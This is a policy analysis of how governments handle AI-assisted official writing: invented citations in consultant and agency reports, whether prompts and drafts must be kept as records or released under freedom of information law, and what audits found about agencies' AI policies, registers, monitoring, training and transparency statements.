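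The wording of such a clause matters. If Newfoundland and Labrador had required Deloitte to say whether it had used AI to write the report, the firm could, by its own account, have answered no. A useful clause would have to cover research, references and quotations as well as writing, apply to subcontractors, and require disclosure on delivery. In Australia, the disclosure came only in the corrected version, too late to prompt a check because the researcher had already found the errors.

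A department may gain more from a promise that a named person at the firm has opened every source, with a refund if that proves false, than from disclosure of AI use. Disclosure prompts the department to check the references more closely, which it should do anyway for a report at that price. The promise covers errors by people as well as by models, and the firm cannot avoid it by arguing about what counts as using AI. Consultants might charge for the extra work, but clients who pay for research surely expect that somebody has read it.

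The official who accepts the report may also have duties. Australia's October 2025 guidance makes staff responsible for content they use, but it covers only public tools, so it would not apply to a consultant's work on Azure OpenAI.

The official might write the rent-subsidy note without AI but take the three studies from a consultant's report. If an AI model had invented one of them, the official could still truthfully tell the manager that no AI had helped with the note. The disclosure rules would not apply, because they concern the drafter's own use of AI. Only someone who looked up the study would find the problem.

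### Why the cases give no error rate

The errors in these five documents came to light because an outsider looked up the references. Nobody has counted the documents that outsiders checked without finding errors, and most official documents never get such a check. A department therefore cannot tell from these cases whether one AI-assisted document in ten contains a false source or one in ten thousand. To find out, somebody would have to check a random sample.

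The cases also skew toward invented studies, which are easy to report. A misquoted figure from a real study is harder to spot, and a journalist who found one could hardly tell whether a model or an official had made the mistake. AI tools may misquote figures more often than they invent studies, but those errors would rarely appear in a list like this one.

The South African draft and the HHS notices both date from 2026, when many assistants searched the web before citing anything. Nobody has said which tools were involved, and the drafters may have used an old or free one, so the two cases are weak evidence about the best current models. They are better evidence that officials could still publish invented references three years after the first government guidance warned staff to check.

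Almost none of the public cases involve internal papers. This gap matters most for the rent-subsidy note, because no opposing lawyer or reporter would normally see it before the minister decided. In the United States, a court would not normally review it either, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally allows challenges only to final agency action. HHS argued that its notices were not final because it had not yet awarded any grants, but Cooper disagreed, since the new criteria already disqualified applicants. A briefing note comes before the decision and does not disqualify anyone, so a false study in it could help shape rent policy without a judge ever seeing the footnote.

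## Which prompts and drafts must be kept, and who can see them?

Outsiders can't tell in any of those five cases whether somebody read a study before citing it, because they have the published document but not the prompts and drafts behind it. Records law determines whether an office must keep that material, and freedom of information law determines whether outsiders may read it. The two laws use different tests, so an office may lawfully delete a prompt that anyone could have requested while it still existed.

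### What makes something a record?

The US Federal Records Act has a two-part test for what counts as a record. The agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business. It must also have preserved the information, or the information must be worth preserving, as evidence of the agency's work or for the value of its contents. An official who asks an assistant about rent subsidies is clearly doing public business, so nearly all the arguments about AI concern the second part.

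NARA applied this test to AI in a memorandum to agencies on 21 August 2026 (AC 11.2026). NARA says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, but what people later do with the material can make it one. Agencies should consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems, controlled it, or must keep it for business or legal reasons. NARA does not weight these six factors and leaves each agency to make its own determinations.

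Its examples are more useful than the list of factors:

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone saved it in an agency system, and circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience | The user keeps it only to refresh their memory |
| Answer to a query | Someone saved it in an agency system and used it for official business | Nobody acted on it |
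| AI meeting summary | Someone circulated it, or it is the official account of the meeting | The user made it for their own recollection |
| Log of a user's AI activity | The agency extracted it for an investigation | It stays in the AI tool and nobody acts on it |
| The software | The agency wrote it or significantly changed it | It is a commercial product such as Gemini or ChatGPT |

Text on the servers of a public tool such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count as "received" until someone captures it in an agency system, for example by downloading it, and uses it officially.

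Saving a prompt in an agency system is part of what makes it a record, so an agency that saves no prompts has fewer records to manage. NARA limits this problem by treating material as a record if the agency needs it for legal or business reasons, even when no retention policy covers it, but the agency decides what it needs.

One of the memo's two worked scenarios concerns drafting. An employee asks an AI platform questions for a white paper and keeps the log in case she needs it, then changes her topic. The material is probably not a record. This is an easy case because she never uses the answers. The memo has no scenario for the more common situation in which an official turns the answers into the final document.

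### How soon can a US agency delete it?

An agency may destroy a federal record only under an approved schedule, but two existing schedules allow very early destruction. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations, and the agency can destroy it as soon as it has no further use for it. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. A final document drafted with AI follows the same schedule as one written without it.

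The careful test makes little difference for drafts. The official may delete the assistant's first draft of the rent-subsidy note at any time if it is not a record. If it is a record, it is probably an intermediary one, which the official may delete when the note is finished.

Another part of the memo supports keeping more, because it requires agencies' policies on AI materials to "document the formulation and execution of basic policies and decisions" and make scrutiny by Congress possible. A housing department could reasonably conclude that it should keep the prompt that produced the evidence in a note to its secretary. NARA suggests that an agency may require its freedom of information staff to keep the prompts they use to search for documents, since the agency may have to prove to a court how it searched. NARA gives no similar example for policy advice, where the reasons for keeping a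 prompt are at least as good.

### The Army's stricter rule

A year earlier, the Army's Chief Information Officer, Leonel Garciga, had taken a much stricter position. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to retain "all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content" as official records, and to capture each round of revision. Garciga reasoned that the features that make AI tools fast can also help people get around records rules on a large scale.

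The memo is not entirely consistent, because it also directs system owners to identify which parts of an exchange qualify as records and to document their criteria. That step would be unnecessary if every interaction were a record. The most sensible reading is that the Army captures everything first and sorts it afterwards.

That order helps because nobody knows, when an official drafts a note, whether it will end up in a lawsuit or an inquiry. Under the NARA approach, somebody needs a reason to save a prompt, and that reason may become clear only after the prompt is gone. The Army also makes the people who run the system responsible for capturing records, so it doesn't depend on drafters remembering. The system would still miss anything a drafter typed into a chatbot on a personal phone.

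Both memos can apply at once, since agencies are mainly responsible for deciding what their records are. The Army memo remains in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds it.

### Australia: everything is a record, but most of it can go

Unlike its American counterpart, the National Archives of Australia starts from the position that all AI-generated content agencies create or receive is a Commonwealth record under the Archives Act 1983. But agencies do not have to keep every output, prompt or chat log. They can destroy low-value material under what Australian law calls "normal administrative practice", which lets staff discard routine papers without specific permission from the archives.

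According to the September 2026 version of the guidance, an agency must keep an AI output if it

- is a final record in its own right,
- contributes substantially to a significant record,
- is evidence of a high-risk or sensitive activity, or
- is something the agency relies on for its information or as evidence of a recommendation or decision.

Staff can discard minor drafts, unused research and text they produced only for reference. Deciding when a draft stops being minor is difficult. The archives treats an output as a "major draft" or supporting research if it contributes significantly to an important final document. Even for a routine document, an agency may decide to keep a substantial AI draft that needed little work to finish. The case for keeping AI drafts therefore grows stronger as AI writing improves. The archives expects staff to increasingly use AI text as the final version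 with little or no review.

An agency needs to keep prompts only when it has kept the output and the prompts help explain how it was produced. The case for keeping them grows stronger with the importance of the document and AI's part in the decision. Some assistants can export prompts, but with others the user has to copy them from the chat by hand, which an official with a deadline may well not do.

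Some business systems make decisions, or generate final content that staff act on with minimal oversight. If such a system limits the evidence an agency can capture, the archives advises a thorough risk analysis of whether the technology is suitable, and the agency may have to reconsider using it. This advice does not cover ordinary drafting assistants, for which the fallback is to copy the evidence manually.

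The archives treats chat logs separately. Some common assistants keep them permanently unless somebody changes the settings, so it tells agencies to set a retention period, configure the software to delete logs routinely and leave users enough time to save what they need. Agencies must also be able to suspend deletion when a lawsuit, an inquiry or a request for access concerns the material. Otherwise a department could lose requested prompts while it was still considering the request.

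### Marking AI's part in the file

Under the Australian archives' rule on marking unreviewed AI text in the metadata, a meeting transcript that goes straight into the records system should have a title or notes field showing that the text is AI-generated and unconfirmed. The rent-subsidy note would not need this mark, because an official rewrote it and a manager approved it.

Two Australian states have gone further. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* requires the metadata for an AI-generated record to confirm that AI produced it and to identify the software and the prompts, inputs or algorithms used. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) calls for a notice on any document that staff generate using AI.

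These marks also help a department find its AI-assisted notes if it wants to sample them and check their references. Under the federal rule, the marks would identify only the documents that nobody had reviewed.

Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* sets the broadest duty, requiring public authorities to "comprehensively document all interactions" with generative AI systems, whether or not staff are using them to write official documents. It also allows authorities to treat content without lasting value as short-term. QChat, the state's own assistant, keeps conversations in the system for three months and disposes of them after six, so authorities must move anything they need for longer into their records systems. Queensland will replace its general records policy on 1 April 2027, and the new policy may clarify how literally authorities should take "all".

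### New Zealand, the UK and Canada

Archives New Zealand took a position early. Archives New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and public and local authority records* (2023) states that AI outputs are public records and that organisations should document their use of AI. The newer guidance in New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI* includes a scenario very close to the briefing note, in which an adviser generates a draft with AI, then reviews and edits it. The adviser may need to keep four things:

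- the final version,
- the AI draft, if it contributed meaningfully to the final version,
- the prompt, if readers would need it to understand how the content came about, and
- documentation of the staff review and approval.

The last item is unusual because it also covers what people did to the text, while most records rules concern the text itself. An approval alone would not show whether anyone had opened the three studies, but a reviewer could easily note that in the same entry. The government describes the scenario as an illustration and refers agencies to Archives New Zealand for authoritative advice on what to keep.

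Neither the UK's National Archives nor Library and Archives Canada appears to have issued comparable advice on prompts, so general rules apply. *Using AI to manage the digital heap*, a UK government guide to sorting old files, describes the British rules. Government organisations must periodically assess the information they hold, record why they are keeping or disposing of it, and send records of historical value to the National Archives or another designated archive. For the rent-subsidy note, the department's own policy would matter more. The *Records and information management policy* (2022) of DLUHC, the ministry then responsible for housing in England, applied to all information in any format. That would include prompts, although the ministry published the policy nearly four months before ChatGPT appeared.

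Under Canada's federal principles on generative AI, staff are to document decisions made with the support of an AI tool and be able to explain them. An official could comply by recording the decision and the reasons for it, without saving any prompts. The Government of Canada also expects drafting with AI to produce mostly short-lived information. The Financial Management Institute of Canada reproduces the principles for finance staff.

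### What survives of the rent-subsidy note

Each of these administrations would keep the final note, as it would any advice to a minister, but they differ on how they treat the prompts and drafts behind it. The table covers a case in which the official used an approved assistant, kept about half of the assistant's draft and put only the finished version in the file.

| Rules | The assistant's first draft | The prompt | For how long |
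|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NARA | Probably an intermediary record, because the official used it to write the note | The same, if the official saved it; otherwise probably not a record | Until the final note exists |
| U.S. Army, if it wrote such a note | Keep | Keep, with every revision | As the Army's schedules require |
| National Archives of Australia | Keep as a major draft or supporting research | Keep if it helps to explain the draft | As the records authority for such advice requires; the chat log goes sooner |
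| New Zealand Government | Keep, since it contributed meaningfully | Keep if readers need it to understand the draft | As the disposal authority requires |
| United Kingdom | Depends on the department | Depends on the department | Depends on the department's schedule |
| Canada | Probably short-lived | Probably short-lived | Until it is no longer useful |

Suppose someone notices a year later that the note gives the study's figure as 13% instead of 31%. In Australia or New Zealand, if the official followed the rules, an investigator could check the assistant's draft. If the draft says 13%, the error probably came from the tool, and the department should warn everyone else who uses it. If it says 31%, the official mistyped the figure. In the United States, the official could lawfully have deleted the draft the day they finished the note, and the investigator would then have to rely on the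 official's memory.

More importantly, a saved prompt would show whether an official chose the conclusion before seeing any evidence. One official might ask for the main evidence on how much of a subsidy landlords absorb, while another might ask for three studies showing that they absorb little, and their finished notes could be identical. The statements from Deloitte Canada and the South African minister pointed to the conclusion coming first, and a saved prompt would confirm this or rule it out.

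Repeating the request later won't reliably recover this information, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time and companies replace their models every few months.

### Does freedom of information cover prompts?

Whether freedom of information law covers a prompt or draft depends mainly on whether the public body holds it when the request arrives, and much less on its value as a record. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, confirms in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that text staff generate with AI for work is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, "along with the prompts used". If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the public body must search the tool. It should also move official information from the tool into its own records system.

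A public body cannot withhold an AI draft just because it is wrong. The ICO advises releasing the text and explaining any doubts about its accuracy. The housing department could therefore have to release a draft containing an invented study, unless an exemption applied.

The regulator announced this guidance in May 2026. Most of it deals with members of the public who use AI to write their requests. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) stresses that the guidance does not change the law. The statement about prompts is an interpretation of an Act that is more than 25 years old.

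How much material someone can get through a freedom of information request depends on the deletion settings. The ICO deletes its own staff's Copilot prompts and responses after seven days, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. This is consistent with its advice if staff move anything official into the records system within the week. If they forget, someone who requests the material on the eighth day will get nothing, and nobody will have broken freedom of information law. However, deleting material to defeat a request that has already arrived is a criminal offence in the UK.

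New Zealand has a similar rule on searches. Before the November 2026 election, the Ombudsman, who handles complaints under the Official Information Act, reminded ministers and agencies to search thoroughly. *The OIA and you* (Office of the Ombudsman, 2026) lists private email accounts, messaging apps and "any AI tools used (including prompts and responses)" as places to search. In October, the office followed with three guides on AI and official information. *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (Office of the Ombudsman, 2026) presents them mainly as a response to a surge in requests and complaints written with AI. It tells agencies that they may use AI to prepare a first response or propose redactions, but remain accountable for the decision.

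People have begun to ask for the prompts behind particular documents. On 25 June 2026, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation answered a request about the prompts it had used in a report mapping regulatory systems. It listed the response publicly as *AI Prompts used in Regulatory systems mapping report* (2026).

The US position is less settled. The August memo covers only the Federal Records Act. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate test, which a document meets if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. A prompt that an official keeps in an assistant's history for convenience might therefore be open to a request even if it is not a federal record. The U.S. Army has resolved this for its own personnel by requiring them to disclose prompts and AI content from official systems on request. Singapore has no general freedom of information law, so the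 public there has no comparable right to request these records.

### The minister's ChatGPT history

The best-known request began with an interview in which Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said he often had conversations with ChatGPT. In January 2025 a New Scientist journalist asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for his entire chat history.

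The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused a request for an export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. In *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), it explained that the account mixed personal and official conversations, and that the Freedom of Information Act covered only the official ones. Separating them in OpenAI's data file would have cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work, the limit above which a central department can refuse a request. DSIT suggested asking instead for a plain-text copy of the prompts and responses Kyle had made as secretary of state, which would fall within the limit.

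The journalist took the suggestion, and the department released the conversations on 11 March 2025. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions on subjects such as suitable podcasts and the slow adoption of AI by small businesses. The department decided which conversations to release based on their purpose rather than who owned the account. By the same test, an official who drafted the rent-subsidy note in a personal ChatGPT account would probably have produced information that the department held.

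One department's decision to release records does not bind another, so New Scientist went too far when it later described the release as a legal precedent. The regulator's 2026 guidance matters more because the regulator decides complaints.

Three days after the release, somebody asked the same department for the official AI prompts and answers of four more of its ministers. The department confirmed that it held such information but refused the request as "vexatious". In British law this can mean simply that a request would impose too great a burden, whatever the requester's motives. DSIT (2025) wrote that it had found a large volume of material, with potentially exempt information spread throughout.

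The refusal is not very convincing. It refers to Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history, which the request did not cover, and suggests narrowing the part about "an email with a specific subject line", although the request mentioned no emails. Both passages appear word for word in DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), a refusal issued the same day. They fit that request, which was for the department's internal messages about the New Scientist story. It looks as though officials copied the reasons from one reply to the other, which casts doubt on how carefully they assessed the burden of the request for prompts.

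The answer to a narrower request that April showed that Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and one of the four, had not used ChatGPT in her official role, according to New Scientist. The magazine also reported that researchers in Canada and Australia had asked for help with similar requests, and that many attempts failed as governments relied more on exemptions.

The regulator does accept refusals based on burden. The ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026), a decision unrelated to AI, concerned a request for the contents of an email box that Lord Morse used during a review of a tax charge. The Commissioner agreed that the request was vexatious because of the work it would involve, though he also upheld complaints about how the Treasury handled its refusal. A department could refuse a request for everything an official has ever typed into an assistant for the same reason, but it would find it much harder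 to refuse a request for the prompts behind one named briefing note, provided that somebody filed them with the note.

### The exemption for internal deliberation

Even a narrow request for the rent-subsidy prompts might fail, because freedom of information laws generally protect some internal discussion so that officials can consider bad options in private. In the UK, the exemption for policy formulation applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Australia and New Zealand also weigh the public interest for comparable material. In the United States, Exemption 5 covers documents that record an agency's deliberations before a decision, and it has no public interest test. However, since 2016 an agency has had to foresee some harm from release, and the protection for deliberations expires after 25 years.

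The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has already used this exemption to withhold AI prompts. The legal advocacy group Democracy Forward had requested records of how a Department of Government Efficiency team used AI at HUD to identify regulations to change or eliminate. HUD withheld more than 100 documents, treating AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" as privileged. The Freedom of the Press Foundation complained that HUD had no apparent Justice Department guidance or legal precedent for this. Democracy Forward has sued HUD and the State Department over their records of generative AI use.

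US cities and state agencies have differed on whether to release employees' conversations with chatbots. Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article by Steve Zansberg, reports that two cities in Washington state and the Texas Department of Transportation released employees' ChatGPT conversations. Colorado Springs refused to give a television station its mayor's exchanges with a chatbot, citing exemptions for deliberation and for work product prepared for elected officials. By September 2026, no US court had published a decision on whether such conversations are accessible under public records laws.

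HUD has a reasonable argument for withholding prompts. An official who rephrases a question five times is working out what to think, as they might in a private notebook. If every attempt could become public, officials might stop asking an assistant about unpopular options, and their advice would suffer. The argument is weaker for the assistant's answers, because the exemption exists to let people speak frankly without risking their careers, and that risk doesn't apply to a chatbot.

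US courts also generally require agencies to release purely factual passages that can be separated from the rest, although they have sometimes protected a selection of facts when the selection itself would reveal the deliberation. HUD could therefore probably withhold a prompt asking which tenants to drop from a subsidy, but it would have more trouble withholding the assistant's summary of three published studies. Errors are also most likely to matter in that summary.

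Zansberg argues for much wider access. He thinks the public is entitled to see the prompts, the training data and the programming behind an AI system's answers, just as it is entitled to know which people helped to form a policy. Agencies cannot provide all of this for commercial assistants, because a department that buys Copilot does not hold the data its developers trained it on. Providing the prompts and answers is more realistic.

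### Keep everything, or keep a little?

Records managers have good reasons not to save every chat. The National Archives of Australia warns that keeping too much raises costs, makes important records harder to find, leaves sensitive information exposed for longer and slows down freedom of information work. Storage is probably the smallest of these problems, since a prompt and a five-page draft take up very little space. Reading the records is a larger burden. If an official took two minutes to decide whether each exchange was relevant, the British limit of 24 hours per request would cover 720 exchanges. Someone who used an assistant ten times a working day would exceed that number in just over three months.

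The number of information requests is also growing. Central government agencies in New Zealand, not counting the police and defence, completed over 87,000 in the last financial year, according to the Office of the Ombudsman. The ICO thinks AI may explain the rise many British public bodies saw in 2025.

Saving everything can also make it harder for the public to see the records. A department with a complete but unsorted log can truthfully claim that searching it would be oppressive, as DSIT did. It could not make that claim about a single briefing note if its staff had filed three relevant pages with each one.

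If an AI assistant chose the studies cited in a note, the prompt and the first draft may be the only evidence of how they got there. In 2022, a minister who doubted the studies could ask the drafter why they had chosen them, and the drafter would have known. A drafter who left the choice to an assistant may not know. This weakens another argument for deletion, which is that governments never filed officials' web searches or recorded most of the thinking behind a note, so deleting prompts only returns offices to where they were in 2022.

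The fear that officials will write more guardedly, or switch to a personal phone, is harder to dismiss, though nobody has measured the effect. It is a good reason to protect exploratory prompts from early release, which the exemptions already allow, but not to destroy them, because a prompt that is secret today can still be available to an auditor, a court or a later minister.

The New Zealand scenario is the best model for this kind of note. The official would save the prompt that asked for evidence, the assistant's first draft and a line recording who checked the studies, and let the rest of the conversation be deleted. That might take five minutes, but it has to happen before the software purges the chat, and a manager clearing the note may not see it for a week or two. With a seven-day setting like the ICO's, the prompt could be gone before anyone asked for it. A department using this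 approach should either set the purge well beyond its usual clearance time or have the assistant save the first exchange to the file automatically.

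## Do public bodies carry out the rules they have adopted?

Before a rule on prompts or footnotes can affect a drafter, the department has to write a local policy, list the AI tools in use, train staff and periodically check how they use the tools. Auditors in Australia and Canada have begun to examine this work, and most of the bodies they looked at had made much more progress on written rules than on the other steps.

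Most of the evidence comes from four audits. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported on the Australian Taxation Office, mainly covering the two years to June 2024. ANAO staff read records and emails, met officials and analysed selected AI models. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), published in September, covers the department that sets the state's AI policy and the Department of Transport and Main Roads, which uses QChat, the state's own AI assistant. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reports on an audit that ran from January to November 2025 and drew on the province's monitoring of its own network. In August 2026 the Audit Office of New South Wales reported on the state's 26 largest agencies and examined AI at 10 that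 use it more heavily. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* summarises the results of the New South Wales audit.

The auditors picked these bodies because they use AI or set rules for it, so results for smaller agencies could be quite different. The findings also don't represent departments in London or Washington.

### Does the department have its own policy?

By the end of June 2024, 56 Australian Government bodies had told the Australian National Audit Office that they had adopted AI, up from 27 a year earlier. Thirty-six of the 56 (64%) had an internal policy on its use, compared with 44% the year before. Only 15 had a policy on assurance, which means confirming that AI systems do what they should.

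Those figures predate the government-wide policy, which took effect two months later and required most federal departments and agencies to name an accountable official and publish a statement on their use of AI, whether or not they had internal rules. When ANAO returned to the subject in June 2026, it assessed those statements and gave no new count of internal policies. The 64% figure has therefore not been updated, although far more agencies now use AI.

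Some departments have not turned government-wide policy into instructions for their own staff. The Tax Office issued a policy on public generative AI tools in December 2023, but its general AI policy, due in 2024, was delayed to December 2025. A year after Queensland's AI governance policy of September 2024, the state's transport department had no department-wide AI policy and had not checked whether its existing IT rules met the new requirements. In New South Wales, five of the 10 agencies had their own AI policy. The others relied on the state's ethics principles or were still drafting a policy.

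Ethics principles are a poor substitute for specific rules when someone is writing a briefing note. An official who reads that AI should be fair and transparent still does not know whether to tell the manager that an AI assistant wrote a paragraph of the note.

Some of these rules were very new. The Tax Office audit mostly covers a period before the federal policy existed, and Queensland's transport department had started using QChat before the state wrote its policy. The auditors were therefore partly measuring how quickly large organisations catch up with new rules. The Queensland auditors considered the state's framework well designed, but wanted clearer guidance on assessing ethical risks and a plan for finding out whether the policy worked.

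### Does anyone know which tools are in use?

All 10 New South Wales agencies kept an AI register, but only four registers included the AI that the agency had formally assessed. A questionnaire asking only whether each agency had a register would have missed these omissions. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk*, also reported that agencies did not consistently register their AI uses.

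Queensland's transport department had no central list. The department responsible for the state's AI policy could not fill the gap, because the information it regularly collected on digital systems did not cover AI. It had not yet decided what agencies must report. The auditors pointed out that the same department already runs a unit that monitors cyber security across the state government, so it had a working model to follow.

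The Tax Office had no central register of its AI models either. Its planning documents describe manually gathering information about them as "costly and time intensive". It planned to finish a register in December 2026.

Registers would be more useful if they also covered what agencies buy from outside suppliers. Only one of the 10 New South Wales agencies had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts. By then, the press had already reported the invented sources in the two Deloitte reports.

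### Does anyone watch how staff use them?

Ontario had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat, and had made it available to all of them by October 2024. Between 22 April and 18 August 2025, about 94% of staff use of popular generative AI websites was still on sites the province had not approved.

From April to August, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI-related websites. Microsoft Defender, the province's security software, scores such sites from zero to 10. The auditors treated scores of five or lower as unsafe, and 244 of the sites scored in that range. The responsible ministry had left many of these sites unblocked on government devices.

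The score rates a website's security and does not show that any data leaked. About 15% of the low-scoring sites featured inappropriate content unrelated to work, so some of the traffic was not official drafting. The 94% would also include officials' personal use of chatbots, such as asking for a recipe.

But the ministry could not tell which visits were for recipes and which were for briefing notes. Its software recorded which sites staff visited, how many people visited them, and the length of their queries or the size of their files. It did not record whether a file contained personal or sensitive information. If an official had pasted the rent-subsidy note into an unapproved chatbot, the log would have shown only the visit and the amount of text.

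The ministry tracked Copilot Chat use as a performance indicator, but it had set no target and did not share the figures with the senior officials who could have asked why use was so low.

Copilot Chat protects government data automatically when staff open it in Microsoft Edge, where the system signs them in. Staff who opened it in Chrome or Firefox without signing in could lose that protection, even though it was the approved tool.

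The ministry accepted the auditors' recommendations. It has since blocked high-risk AI sites and reports about 23,000 monthly users of Copilot Chat, or roughly 42% of the province's 55,000 staff. The auditors have not verified this and plan to follow up in two years. The new figure is a count of people, while the earlier one was a share of use, so most of those 23,000 people may still do most of their prompting elsewhere.

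Queensland's transport department did not monitor how its staff used QChat, the state government's approved assistant, although it had a dashboard showing user activity and summaries of conversation types. Between February 2024 and June 2025, 18,950 people across the state government held 383,000 conversations with QChat, 72,000 of them in the transport department. About 135 people in the department used it on an average day, so reading the summaries once a month would have been a small job.

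The transport department relied on QChat's default safeguards. Microsoft builds some protection into the model, and the state's digital department adds standing instructions that block harmful content and keep the answers in a suitable tone. Each department can also add its own instructions, called "entity prompts", for example to correct out-of-date information about how it is organised, but the transport department had added none.

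The default safeguards target requests for illegal or harmful material, such as help with making weapons or harassing someone, so they might not catch an invented study in a paragraph on rent subsidies. A housing department could add its own instruction telling the assistant to cite only documents the user has attached. This would not guarantee accurate citations, but it would make them easier to check.

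The state's digital department also held data on content safety that it had not shared with the departments using QChat. Together, the digital and transport departments had most of what they needed to spot misuse. Everingham reports in *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards* that the transport department promised to introduce monitoring by the end of 2025 and run an AI literacy campaign by September 2026. Both dates have passed, and a follow-up audit would be needed to establish whether the monitoring changed anything.

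The Tax Office had assigned two groups of senior officials to monitor compliance with its policy on public generative AI tools and report breaches. The groups met a total of 26 times up to August 2024 and reviewed applications to use particular tools, but they received no reports on whether staff were following the policy.

By December 2024 more than 2,000 Tax Office staff were using approved generative AI tools, and the office knew of six breaches, each reported by the official responsible. The resulting breach rate of about 0.3% excludes any breaches that staff did not report. Ontario's auditors might also have found only a handful of cases if they had relied on self-reports instead of network data. The Tax Office may well have had fewer problems than Ontario, for instance if it blocked more websites, but its own figures could not have shown this.

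### Have staff had the training?

Ontario launched a voluntary course on responsible use of AI in January 2024. By August 2025, 1,800 staff, or 3% of the workforce, had completed it. That spring and summer, 12,000 staff visited AI websites, so at least 10,200 of them, or 85%, had not finished the course.

The auditors thought well of the course itself, which covers what staff may upload to Copilot Chat, the risk of misinformation and the reasons to avoid public tools. A course that Queensland's transport department introduced in 2024 also had poor uptake, which the auditors described only as "low". The department was considering adding the material to its mandatory training. Agencies in New South Wales named poor AI literacy among staff and the use of unauthorised tools as barriers.

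This supports Australia's decision to make basic AI training compulsory for federal staff. Voluntary courses probably attract people who are already careful. But completion rates are a limited measure, because an official can click through a course in half an hour and still not open the studies cited in a footnote.

### Did anyone assess the tools first?

Several of the rules require an agency to assess an AI system before staff rely on it. The Tax Office had its own data ethics framework, but in August 2024, 74% of the 43 AI models it had built and put into use lacked a completed ethics assessment. Most of those models look for errors or risks in tax returns and do not draft anything, but they show that even an agency that regards itself as a leader in data governance can fall far short of a framework it wrote itself.

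Compliance was better in New South Wales, where 13 of the 15 AI projects that auditors reviewed had gone through the state's assessment framework and the other two predated it. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment.

Public bodies also need to act on their assessments. Queensland's transport department assessed QChat's security in August 2024 and listed actions to take, including an AI policy, staff training and a process for handling privacy breaches. A year later, it had not completed all of them.

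Ontario's clearest lapse concerned software that writes medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, asked vendors for assessments of security threats and privacy risks, but approved five vendors that did not supply them. It also gave the accuracy of the notes only 4% of the marks, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario. It set no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could in principle have scored zero for it and still won approval.

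### What do agencies tell the public?

Since February 2025, most Australian federal bodies have had to publish an AI transparency statement. Two research teams searched for these statements in the second half of 2025.

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, matched 198 of 221 listed federal bodies to websites. They searched first with software and then by hand, and collected 110 statements. They found no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover. The Digital Transformation Agency considered 92 agencies to be bound by the policy and compliant with it.

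*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 search of 173 bodies' websites that found 101 statements. The search found none for the other 72 bodies, or 42%. This probably overstates the number of agencies breaking the rules, because the researchers compiled their list from a government directory, counted far more bodies as eligible than the Digital Transformation Agency did, and accepted only pages with a title close to "AI Transparency Statement". The count of 30 is closer to the true number, but it also includes bodies that may have had no duty to publish.

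The content of the statements is the bigger problem. Weatherall and colleagues found that 19 of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased the DTA's standard without adding anything of substance. Eleven did not say that the agency had appointed an accountable official, and eight of those agencies were using AI. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, including seven from agencies that used AI. Another 14 clearly stated that the agency did not use AI.

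Pan and colleagues sorted all 2,923 sentences in their collection by topic. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations, in about eight passages on average. About 92% of statements covered monitoring and 74% covered the effect on the public, but only 41% defined AI. The typical statement was about 500 words long and scored at a college reading level on a standard readability formula.

GPT-5 also graded the statements for plain language, and the average was 1.55 out of four. That result deserves less weight because a person checked only ten of the grades. The model also treated words such as "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic, so no statement got the mark for simple wording.

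Many agencies promise that a person makes the final decision, but their published statements generally do not describe how that person reviews the AI's work or how often they overrule it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the promise alone whether reviewers open every source or approve drafts unread.

The most common use in the statements is workplace productivity, often with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Pan and colleagues argue that buying an established product deals with much of the security risk but does not settle which tasks staff give it, such as drafting policy or summarising sensitive briefs. In the case of the rent-subsidy note, a citizen could learn from the statement that the housing department has Copilot, but not that Copilot chose the evidence the minister relied on.

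An agency that publishes a poor statement, or none, faces little risk. Neither the policy nor the standard sets a penalty, and Weatherall and colleagues think a court would be unlikely to enforce either, since Australian courts are reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a mere policy. Agencies had to send the DTA a link to each statement, but the DTA had published no list of them when the team began its research. The team recommends that the DTA publish one and note which statements may fall short of the standard.

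Compliance seems to have improved since, at least among the big departments. ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities*, dated 25 June 2026, confirmed that the bodies it covered had published a statement wherever the standard required it. It still found that the statements did not describe AI use to the public clearly and consistently. The DTA had reviewed the statements and was working on better guidance.

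Agencies do edit these pages after publishing them. ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Office of Financial Management* tracks one small agency's statement, which changed three times between November 2025 and June 2026. The tracker marks wording that looks like a template, including the sentence naming the accountable official. Every agency has to write that sentence, so using a template is no great fault, but it tells a reader little about what happens in that office.

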